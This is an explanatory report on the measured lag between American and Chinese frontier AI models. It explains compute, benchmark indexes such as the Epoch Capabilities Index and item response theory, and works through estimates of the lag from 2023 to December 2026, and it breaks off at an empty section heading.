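# The measured gap between American and Chinese frontier AI models, and what explains the American lead

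## The two countries' models and three explanations for a lead

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability that any developer has reached at a given date. Most are large language models, which read and write text and code and can carry out long tasks on a computer. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and their hardware, the most capable models since 2023 have all come from the United States. The best Chinese models have reached the same levels later. The lag is the time between one country reaching a level of capability and the other reaching it.

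The lag is short compared with the difference in resources. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of the world's AI computing power since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%. Yet Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the leading Chinese model that anyone can download as only 93 days behind the best public American one on December 3, 2026. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan said that China's top models trail by "several months or more" and that its laboratories are short of computing power, partly because of American export controls and partly because they have less money. In the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a group of forecasters asks why China would be only three to six months behind if America has five times the computing power.

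### The developers

Four American companies matter most. OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini. Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, makes Grok.

Three of the Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, are startups. DeepSeek's R1 model shook global stock markets after its release in January 2025 because it competed with American models and was more cost-effective (ABC News, *China closes the technology gap with the US*, 2026). Moonshot, based in Beijing, makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, makes the GLM series. The other two developers are large internet companies: Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and ByteDance, which created TikTok and makes the models behind the Doubao chatbot.

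Many Chinese firms publish their models' weights along with detailed technical reports, while most of the top American models are closed, as Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can download an open-weight model, host it on their own machines and modify it, though they do not usually get the training data. Customers use a closed model by sending requests to the developer's servers, through a subscription or an API (an interface that lets other software use the model for a fee). DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have published the weights of their main models, but ByteDance has mostly kept its strongest models closed.

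There are exceptions on both sides. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before it released GPT-5, a stronger, closed model. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on December 1, 2026. Alibaba has changed course more than once. In 2025 it offered Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max only through an API. In August 2026 it promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max within about a week, according to *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026). Three months later it kept the weights of its next flagship closed, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026).

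### How a model is made

A large language model is a neural network, which consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters. A model's parameters start as random values, and training adjusts them in two main stages.

The first stage is pretraining. The developer runs text and code through the network as trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. After enough repetitions the network has learned a great deal about language, facts and programming, but it is still awkward to use because it only continues whatever text it receives.

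Post-training turns this network into a useful product. Developers usually train the model first on examples of good answers and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Mathematics problems with known answers and programs that must pass a set of tests suit this method because a computer can do the scoring. Reinforcement learning also produced the reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a near doubling in the pace of progress to April 2024, and notes that this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning.

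A developer can also post-train an existing model further instead of pretraining a new network. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, explains that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced in October 2026, is a post-trained version of the Kimi K3 it had released in July. This matters when comparing dates, because a laboratory can reach a higher level of capability within a few months using a network it already has.

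### Computing power and what developers get from it

"Compute" is short for "computing power" and can refer to two quantities. Compute holdings are the total AI computing capacity that a company or country owns or can rent. Renting matters because OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their capacity from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train one model.

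For pretraining, a standard rule of thumb gives the training compute from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the number of operations per parameter for each token, about two to produce the prediction and about four to work out the correction. The formula counts only active parameters because many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, from 2025, has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active, and Alibaba reported training it on about 36 trillion tokens. Six times 22 billion times 36 trillion is roughly 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which matches the figure in Epoch AI's database. Post-training adds to the total. Epoch lists Moonshot's Kimi K2 at 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations and Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning model Moonshot built from it, at 4.2 × 10²⁴, so the further training added about 40%.

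A fivefold difference between two countries' chip holdings need not mean a fivefold difference between their best models, because holdings can differ widely from the compute used to train a model. A laboratory needs chips for the final training run, but also for the many smaller experiments before it and for answering its customers. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had outgrown its capacity. The AI Futures Project argues that the compute concentrated in a single project is what matters, and that both countries spread their chips over many companies and over uses other than AI.

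Equal amounts of training compute also don't produce equal models. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. It improves when someone finds a better network design, a better training procedure or better data. For example, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took less than a quarter of that. Yet gpt-oss-120b scores about 140 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, while GPT-4 scores about 126. Part of this gain is not strictly from training, because gpt-oss-120b reasons at length before it answers and so uses more compute per question.

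Data alone can make a large difference. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but achieved comparable results on several benchmarks. The report credits this to the model's developers removing poor material and duplicates from the data and choosing carefully what to keep.

Effective compute combines the two quantities:

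effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose one developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations and a second developer has 1 × 10²⁶. Suppose also that the first developer has better methods and gets 1.6 times as much out of each operation. If the second developer's efficiency counts as 1, the first has an effective compute of 8 × 10²⁶ and the second 1 × 10²⁶, a ratio of eight to one.

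We can convert that ratio into a time lag if we know how fast the leader's effective compute grows. If it doubles every four months, the leader needed three doublings, or twelve months, to grow eightfold, so the second developer is where the leader was a year ago. These numbers are invented, but they help explain how a rival with a small fraction of the leader's resources can be only months behind when the leader is growing by large multiples every year.

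### Three explanations

Researchers and officials usually attribute the American lead to one or more of three things: chips, secrets, and how quickly those secrets become known.

If the lead is compute-bound, the two sides know roughly the same methods, and American developers are ahead because they have the computing power for larger training runs and more experiments. Chinese developers would then close most of the gap if they had as many chips.

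If the lead is secrets-bound, American developers are ahead because they use techniques, datasets and engineering know-how that they do not disclose. A Chinese laboratory with as many chips would still trail until it rediscovered these methods or obtained them another way.

Under rapid diffusion, new methods reach Chinese developers after a short delay, through published papers, open weights, staff who change employers, and imitation. American developers then stay ahead only as long as they keep finding new methods, and the lag is roughly the time a method takes to spread.

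These explanations can all be true together, so the open question is how much each contributes. In the invented example, the fivefold advantage in training compute accounts for a little over nine of the twelve months, and the 1.6-fold advantage in methods for a little under three. (The months add up although the advantages multiply, because each doubling takes the same time.) The second developer would still be about nine months behind if it learned all of the first one's methods overnight, and about three months behind if it instead received the chips and had put them to use. Nobody outside the real developers has their efficiency figures, and estimates of training compute for the newest closed models are often missing or speculative.

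The effects of secrets and chips are also harder to separate than the arithmetic implies. Developers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments take compute, so part of the apparent advantage in secrets may come from an earlier advantage in chips. Some methods help only in very large training runs, so a laboratory without the compute for such runs could know about them and gain little.

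Secrets and diffusion differ mainly in how fast knowledge spreads. *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race* describes companies hiring key staff from one another to get the "secret sauce" behind a rival's capability, which spreads knowledge slowly and at high cost. If the same knowledge spread within a few weeks, little of a lead based on secrets would remain.

Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can raise a follower's capability without the follower learning how the stronger model was made. It raises the follower's algorithmic efficiency, as defined above, but only while there is a stronger model to learn from.

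*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides the subject differently. It separates what China produces itself (domestic compute, talent and data) from what it derives from the United States. The American-derived sources it lists include smuggled chips, distillation, purchased environments for reinforcement learning, espionage and returning researchers. Smuggled chips belong under compute, and most of the rest are ways that methods or capabilities spread. The division is meant for a different question, which is what would happen to the lag if American companies slowed down.

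The cause of the lead matters for policy because different measures address different causes. If the lead comes from compute, chip export controls affect it. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes these controls as a way to choke off China's supply of compute. If the lead comes from laboratory secrets, better protection of those secrets preserves it. Limits on publication and open weights slow diffusion.

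## How benchmark scores become a lag in months

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. To turn scores into a lag, an analyst puts models from different years on a common scale, then counts the months since the leading country reached the other country's present level.

### Why raw scores are not enough

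In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) gave four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek a set of competition mathematics problems called OTIS-AIME-2025. All four scored between 90% and 100%, but their scores ranged from 32% to 71% on a set of difficult cybersecurity challenges. The mathematics test was saturated, meaning that strong models score so close to the top that it no longer separates them.

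Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so scores from 2023 and 2026 usually come from different tests and can't be compared directly. Old models get almost everything wrong on today's hardest tests, so retesting them doesn't solve the problem. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) scores models going back to 2023 on the tests in use in June 2026, but reports that the order of the weakest ones is noisy. It leaves out one model, Solar Mini, because the new tests ranked it above stronger models from the same period.

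Most models also have scores on only some of the benchmarks. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, picked benchmarks to suit each period, using "a combination of personal taste and popularity". *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a statistical method to put models and benchmarks on a single numerical scale, which allows comparisons between models that have no benchmarks in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew out of this work.

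### Item response theory

Both CAISI and Epoch AI use item response theory, which psychologists and educators developed to compare students who had taken different exams. The idea is to estimate the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. CAISI treats models as the students and individual benchmark tasks as the questions, and uses the simplest version of the theory:

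p = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ (theta) is the model's capability, δ (delta) is the task's difficulty, and p is the probability that the model solves the task. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance rises to 73% if the model's capability is one unit above the difficulty and to 88% if it is two units above, and falls to 27% if it is one unit below.

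Nobody knows the capabilities or difficulties in advance, so a computer program searches for the values whose predicted probabilities best match the recorded successes and failures.

An invented example shows how this links models that haven't all taken the same tests. Suppose an older model, A, solves 50% of test X and 27% of test Y, and that all the tasks within a test are equally hard. Then A's capability equals the difficulty of X, and Y is one unit harder than X. A newer model, B, has never taken X but solves 73% of Y, so B is one unit above Y and two units above A. The formula also predicts that B would solve 88% of X. With real data, such comparisons never agree perfectly, so the program finds the estimates that best fit all the scores. CAISI's fit covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to each of five subject areas and to each benchmark within an area.

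CAISI reports capability in points, like the Elo ratings of chess players. The points are easiest to understand through odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In the formula above the odds equal e raised to the power θ − δ, so a given difference in capability between two models multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. On an Elo scale, 400 points correspond to a factor of ten:

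difference in points = 400 × log₁₀(ratio of the odds)

A difference of 200 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 3.2, which CAISI rounds to three. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, a difference of 261 points, so GPT-5.5 had about 4.5 times the odds of solving any given task. On a task that Opus 4.6 had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 82% of the time.

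### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI applies the same theory to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks, and adds one more quantity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α (alpha) is the benchmark's slope. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Two benchmarks called WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark is therefore good at ranking models that are close together, but it saturates after a smaller amount of progress. CAISI's formula has no slope, a choice it explains by the simpler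 version's "strong predictive performance".

Epoch AI sets the scale of the ECI by placing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. It needs these reference points because the formula would predict the same scores if every capability and difficulty rose by ten points, or if they all doubled and the slopes halved. An ECI value is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts.

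According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index uses each model's best score on each benchmark under any setting, such as different levels of reasoning effort. A model qualifies if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90% after adjusting for random guessing. The fit uses only benchmark scores, so a model's release date and training compute don't affect its ECI. It produces a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch publishes the average of that range and an interval that should contain the true value with 90% probability.

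Epoch refits all its scores when new results arrive, so old scores change. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in an earlier table and 146.5 in a later one, while GPT-5.2 rose from 152.0 to 153.7. To calculate a lag, analysts should therefore take the American and Chinese scores from the same fit.

### An index with weights chosen by hand

The Artificial Analysis Index, from a firm that tests AI models, is a weighted average of benchmark results on a scale from 0 to 100. The firm chooses the benchmarks and the weights, and the index does not model difficulty. In the June 2026 version (Artificial Analysis, 2026), the largest weight, 20%, went to GDPval-AA, a test of office work. Terminal-Bench, which tests models on command-line tasks, had 16%, a set of banking tasks had 14%, and the physics test CritPt had 6%. A gain of ten percentage points on Terminal-Bench therefore added 1.6 points to the index,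 while the same gain on CritPt added 0.6, however hard either gain was to achieve.

The firm also replaces tests that no longer distinguish the best models well enough, which is why it removed IFBench in June. Version 5.0.1 weights knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge at 25% each. Five of its nine tests were not in the June version, and the other four have been revised. A 57 under one version is therefore not comparable with a 57 under the other, and the firm has to rerun older models to compare them with new ones.

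Anyone can see what goes into the index, and every model takes the same tests under similar conditions. Artificial Analysis considers it the most useful existing metric for comparing language models. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) disagrees in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, and calculates that agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the June version. In scaling01's view, the index measures everyday usefulness, and the ECI is the better measure of general capability. China's estimated lag depends heavily on which of the two is used, as the example of Kimi K3 below shows.

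### Backward-looking and forward-looking lag

The usual meaning of "months behind" is the backward-looking lag:

backward-looking lag = today's date − T

T is the first date on which the leader had a model at least as capable as the follower's best model today. Suppose a Chinese model released today scores 150, and the first American model to score 150 or more came out five months ago. The lag is then five months. If no better Chinese model appears in the next month, the lag will grow to six months, whatever American companies release. A graph of the lag therefore rises gradually over time and drops suddenly when the follower releases a better model.

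The lag therefore depends on when analysts measure it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the follower's release date in place of today's date, so it measures each model's lag when it is smallest. *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, by Epoch AI, instead averages the lag over every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. Epoch's rule for T is also looser than the formula above. It uses the most recent date on which the best model in the world was "not significantly better" than the follower's, so a model that scores slightly lower can count as equal, which shortens the lag. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, has an ECI of 151.6 in Epoch's table, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already reached 153.5 on November 18, 2025. By the strict formula, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind on the day it came out.

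The forward-looking lag runs in the other direction. It is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, and it is a forecast, because that date has not arrived. The two lags are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed. If both advance in straight lines and the follower is now G points behind, then

backward-looking lag = G ÷ (points the leader gains per year)

forward-looking lag = G ÷ (points the follower gains per year)

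Epoch AI finds that the ECI of the best models has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. A follower seven points behind would have a backward-looking lag of half a year. If the follower gained only ten points a year, it would need more than eight months to reach the leader's present level.

### Jumps between releases

Companies release models every few weeks or months, so measured capability rises in steps, and a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American models. An analyst can bracket the lag by counting from the release date of each. Counting from the higher-scoring American model tends to understate the lag, because American developers probably passed the Chinese model's level some time before that release. Counting from the lower-scoring one tends to overstate it, because that model had not quite reached the Chinese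 model's level.

The alternative is to fit a trend line to each country's best models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. This estimate depends less on the timing of any single release and shows whether the lag is growing or shrinking. But the estimate also depends on the shape of line the analyst chooses, and a line fitted to several years of data is slow to reflect a real acceleration in progress.

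### A worked example: Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. *Kimi K3* states that the model still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance, but many of its benchmark results were close to theirs or better. The analyst scaling01 calculated how far behind Kimi K3 was on both indexes. The table converts days to months at 30.4 days per month.

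| Index | Method | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Next American model above | Claude Fable 5, 37 days earlier | 1.2 months |
| Artificial Analysis | Next American model below | Claude Opus 4.8, 49 days earlier | 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis | Trend lines | Distance between two fitted curves | 2.9 months |
| ECI | Next American model above | GPT-5.4 Pro, 133 days earlier | 4.4 months |
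| ECI | Next American model below | GPT-5.3 Codex, 161 days earlier | 5.3 months |
| ECI | Trend lines | Distance between two fitted lines | 6.1 months |

Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Index. Opus 4.8 had scored 56 and Fable 5 had scored 60, so 57 is a quarter of the way between them. The two were released 12 days apart, so by this estimate American models reached 57 three days after Opus 4.8's release. That was 46 days, or about 1.5 months, before Kimi K3.

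Because the index runs from 0 to 100, scaling01 fitted S-shaped trend curves, which flatten towards both ends. The American and Chinese curves were 2.9 months apart, almost twice the lag of about 1.5 months for Kimi K3 itself, and scaling01 left open whether that model was an outlier or a real break in the Chinese trend. If both curves continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on this index in late 2027.

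Kimi K3 had no official ECI score at the time, so the analyst first estimated one from its Artificial Analysis score, since the two indexes rise and fall together. Because the ECI has no upper limit, the analyst stretched the Artificial Analysis scale near its ends before fitting a straight line between the two. The estimate was 158.3, with an 80% interval from 154.5 to 162.0. After Epoch published its first results for the model, scaling01 calculated an ECI directly from those results and benchmarks that Moonshot had reported. This gave 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. Kimi K3 was almost three points weaker on the broader set of tests than its Artificial Analysis score implied, which is about two and a half months of progress at the frontier's usual pace.

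Kimi K3's preliminary ECI of 155.5 fell between those of GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI released on February 5, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on March 5. It was much closer to GPT-5.3 Codex, so the interpolated lag was 5.3 months, at the long end of the bracket. The trend lines gave a lag of 6.1 months because the fitted American line passed 155.5 in mid-January, about three weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. Kimi K3 did not contribute to the difference, since Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* places it exactly on the Chinese trend line.

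The forward-looking calculation estimates when Chinese models will match Claude Mythos Preview, which scaling01 chose as the target and Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. Anthropic had published a score for the model only on its own version of the ECI. That score converts to about 161 on Epoch's scale, with a 90% interval from 158 to 166. The Chinese trend line reaches 161 on March 7, 2027, eleven months after the announcement. With the target fixed at 161, uncertainty in the Chinese line alone puts the date between late December 2026 and mid-June 2027, a lag of 8.7 to 14.4 months.

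The eleven months are counted from Anthropic's announcement. About three of them had passed when Kimi K3 came out in mid-July, which left a little under eight. Much of the difference between "six months behind" and "eleven months behind" comes from the choice of starting point and target. The same analysis also fitted separate lines to individual companies. Moonshot's line would reach 161 on December 23, 2026 and Z.ai's on December 31, both between eight and nine months after the announcement.

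### Have later models borne out the forecast?

The forecast for when a Chinese model will reach Mythos Preview's level, a score of 161, is still unresolved in December 2026. Its central date is March 2027. If Kimi K3.1 Pro or another Chinese model scores 161 well before then, the forecast will have been too pessimistic about China.

Other evidence since July suggests that the ECI was the better guide. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open-weight model five ECI points behind the best closed one on September 1. We would expect a gap of about that size if Kimi K3's true score was close to the preliminary 155.5, since scaling01 lists Fable 5 at 160.

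The Artificial Analysis Index had implied a faster catch-up, and in October this briefly looked right. Franzen reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the index when Moonshot announced it. By early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). In July, Kimi K3 had been three points behind Fable 5. Artificial Analysis has rebuilt the index since July, so these figures do not establish that the gap widened, but it does not appear to be about to close.

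A bolder forecast has already failed. Doubleword's *Prediction*, a company blog post, predicted in its title that a frontier open-source model would arrive on December 3, 2026. On that day, Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged by 93 days, according to Raschka's calculation, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, lagged by 177. Doubleword's own data gave reason to doubt the forecast, because although open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two in coding, their average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months for the whole period.

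### How large the errors are

All of these figures are quite uncertain, partly because the scores are. At 14 points a year, one ECI point corresponds to about 26 days, and the 90% interval for Kimi K3 was more than four points wide. Based on the scores in Epoch's table from May 2026, a model at the bottom of that interval would have been about seven months behind in July, and a model at the top about three.

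The American scores are uncertain too. In the same table, GPT-5.4 Pro has an interval from 155.1 to 165.4, which is equivalent to almost nine months of progress. The difference between two models' scores is probably less uncertain than such intervals suggest, because Epoch measures both models against the same two anchor models, so an error in the length of the scale moves both scores in the same direction.

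Small changes in a score can also move a model from one bracket to the next. In the May table, GPT-5.3 Codex scored 155.9, which is 0.4 points above the 155.5 that scaling01 calculated for Kimi K3 in July. If GPT-5.3 Codex had kept that score, it would have been the next American model above Kimi K3, and GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, would have been the next one below. The bracket would then have been 5.3 to 7.1 months instead of 4.4 to 5.3.

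The trend lines depend on few models. Only 23 of the 324 open-weight models in *How far behind is open-source AI?* beat every open model before them. Chinese companies made many of the recent ones, but that is still only a handful of record-setting Chinese models a year, and fewer from any one company. A single strong release can change the slope of Moonshot's line, and a release that slips by two months adds two months to the measured lag. Forecasts that follow the fastest-improving companies also have a selection effect because, as scaling01 points out, these are the companies whose risky bets happened to work.

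Finally, measuring the lag with one number treats capability as a single quantity, but a model can be ahead in one skill and far behind in another. Soon after its release, Kimi K3 ranked first in a comparison of website code based on human preferences, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631, The Decoder reported. But it solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics on which some OpenAI and Anthropic models came close to 90%.

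Epoch AI deals with this partly by calculating separate scores for different subjects. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that Epoch keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit, then re-estimates the model's capability from the tests in one subject. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. The cybersecurity version also draws on tests outside the general index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that, on that scale, the best open-weight model in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier.

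## The measured gap from 2023 to December 2026

### From GPT-4 to DeepSeek-R1

Epoch AI has the longest series comparing the two countries on a single measure, the ECI, covering January 2023 to December 2025. American developers made every frontier model in that period. Chinese models trailed the frontier by seven months on average, with a lag that ranged from four to 14 months.

For each day, Epoch took the best Chinese model so far and counted how long ago the leading American model had last scored the same or lower. It treated scores within one point of each other as equal. It left out the first record-setting model on each side, Meta's LLaMA-65B and Baichuan's Baichuan1-7B, because these were probably not at the true frontier. The result is an average over days, so it includes both the long waits between Chinese releases and the days just after one.

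The 14-month maximum comes from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. No Chinese model passed it until May 2024. In a separate comparison of open and closed models, Epoch AI names DeepSeek-V2 as the open model that caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months. DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126, but Epoch counted them as equal because the difference was within the margin of error.

Judging by Epoch's scores, the four-month minimum is probably the gap between Google's first preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking, though Epoch does not name the models. Alibaba released its model on July 25, 2025, exactly four months after Google's preview, and it scored 145.3 to the preview's 144.0. DeepSeek's R1 had come almost as close in January 2025. Raschka, using a different index, puts R1 130 days, or 4.3 months, behind. R1 was released 130 days after September 12, 2024,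 when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model.

Scores on some individual tests converged even more during 2024. Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2025 compared the best American and Chinese results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The American lead fell from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to a fraction of a point a year later.

Chinese models improved a great deal that year. SemiAnalysis combined several benchmarks into a composite score and found that DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. But GPT-4o was more than seven months old by then, and OpenAI had since released its first reasoning models. MMLU was also close to saturation, so a gap of less than a point on it does not mean the lag had fallen to a few days.

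### The gap reopened in late 2025

In the second half of 2025, American scores rose quickly while Chinese scores hardly moved. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking, released in July, scored 2.2 points below xAI's Grok 4, then the best American model in Epoch's data at 147.4, and the two models' 90% intervals overlapped. By December, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154.0, while the best Chinese score was 145.3, from Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba had released in September.

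The American lead had therefore grown from 2.2 points to 8.7 in about five months. The lag in months grew too. At the end of the year, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, so China was more than eight months behind.

Chinese models may have improved slightly more than these scores imply. In November, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it the most capable Chinese model up to that time, though still behind the leading American ones. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.1 on the ECI, a little below Alibaba's July model, but the difference is well within the margin of error. When Epoch refitted its scores in May 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2, from December, scored 0.7 points above the July model, which is still a small gain compared with American progress in the same months.

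*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, reached a similar conclusion by comparing open and closed models, using about 110 scores from 17 benchmarks. It found that open models came closest to closed ones around the release of R1 in January 2025, and later lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Most of the leading open models in that period were Chinese, so this is indirect evidence that the gap between the countries had also grown.

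### The first half of 2026

Epoch AI's US–China series ends in December 2025, but the scores Epoch published in May 2026 are enough to extend it through April. The table below uses the strict formula for backward-looking lag to show the lag just before and on the day of two Moonshot releases.

| Date in 2026 | Best Chinese model | ECI | First American model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
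| January 26 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 | o3, April 2025 | 9.4 months |
| January 27 | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 5.7 months |
| April 19 | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8.4 months |
| April 20 | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.0 months |

The measured lag fell by almost four months between January 26 and January 27. The 8.4-month lag for April 19 is less certain than the other figures because GLM-5.1 scored only 0.06 points below GPT-5. If it had scored slightly higher, it would have been compared with an American model from the autumn, and the lag would have been five or six months. But Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which scored clearly below GPT-5, gives a lag of 8.0 months on April 6, so a lag of about eight months in early April does not depend on GLM-5.1.

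CAISI's results fall within the same range. After testing DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, CAISI put it about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 just over six months (187 days) later, on June 16.

For this comparison, CAISI downloaded the model's weights and ran them on its own servers rather than relying on Z.ai's figures. It reproduced two of Z.ai's reported results to check that it had set the model up correctly. It tested the model on mathematics, science, software engineering and cybersecurity, and used item response theory to combine the results.

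The difference between GLM-5.2 and the best American models varied greatly across those tests. On OTIS-AIME-2025, the set of competition problems that strong models had already saturated, GLM-5.2 solved 98.6% and GPT-5.5 solved all of them. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 95.5%. The gap was much wider on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%.

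Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2 more favorably, placing its coding ability roughly between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. By that account, the model's lag in coding was between 19 and 61 days, the time since those two models had come out. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but in CAISI's own software test it was significantly weaker than Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February.

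### Open models against closed models

Many of the figures that news reports give for China's lag are for how far open-weight models trail closed ones. That comparison overlaps with the one between Chinese and American models, but the two can give different results.

Epoch has published two estimates of how far open models trail on average. In October 2025 it found that they had trailed by 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. In May 2026 it found an average of four months for the year so far. The second figure lies inside the first one's interval, and Epoch had changed its method in between, so these two numbers alone are weak evidence that the gap was growing.

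The first of these averages is only half the seven-month average in Epoch's US–China series, although both use the same index and cover almost the same period. One reason is that some of the best open models were American. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1-405B, which Epoch rated on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time. This American release completely closed the gap between open and closed models, and it stayed closed until OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

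Another reason is that Epoch calculated the two figures differently. In the US–China series, a Chinese model had to come within one point of an American model to count as equal. In the October comparison, an open model counted as equal whenever the difference was not statistically significant, which often allows a larger difference. The October figure averages how long open models took to reach each level of capability, whereas the US–China figure averages the lag over every day.

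The size of the gap depends heavily on how ties are counted. Epoch AI calculated that the average gap for January to May 2026 would rise from four months to six if an open model had to beat the closed model's score, not just match it, to count as having caught up. The average difference in score was eight points, with a 90% interval from seven to 11. At the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, eight points take almost seven months, which fits the six-month figure better than the four-month one.

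Epoch AI's later findings on open models each concern a particular skill. Its *Open-weight models* lists a September 2026 finding of a lag of about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture, and an October finding of a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

### Gaps reported as percentages

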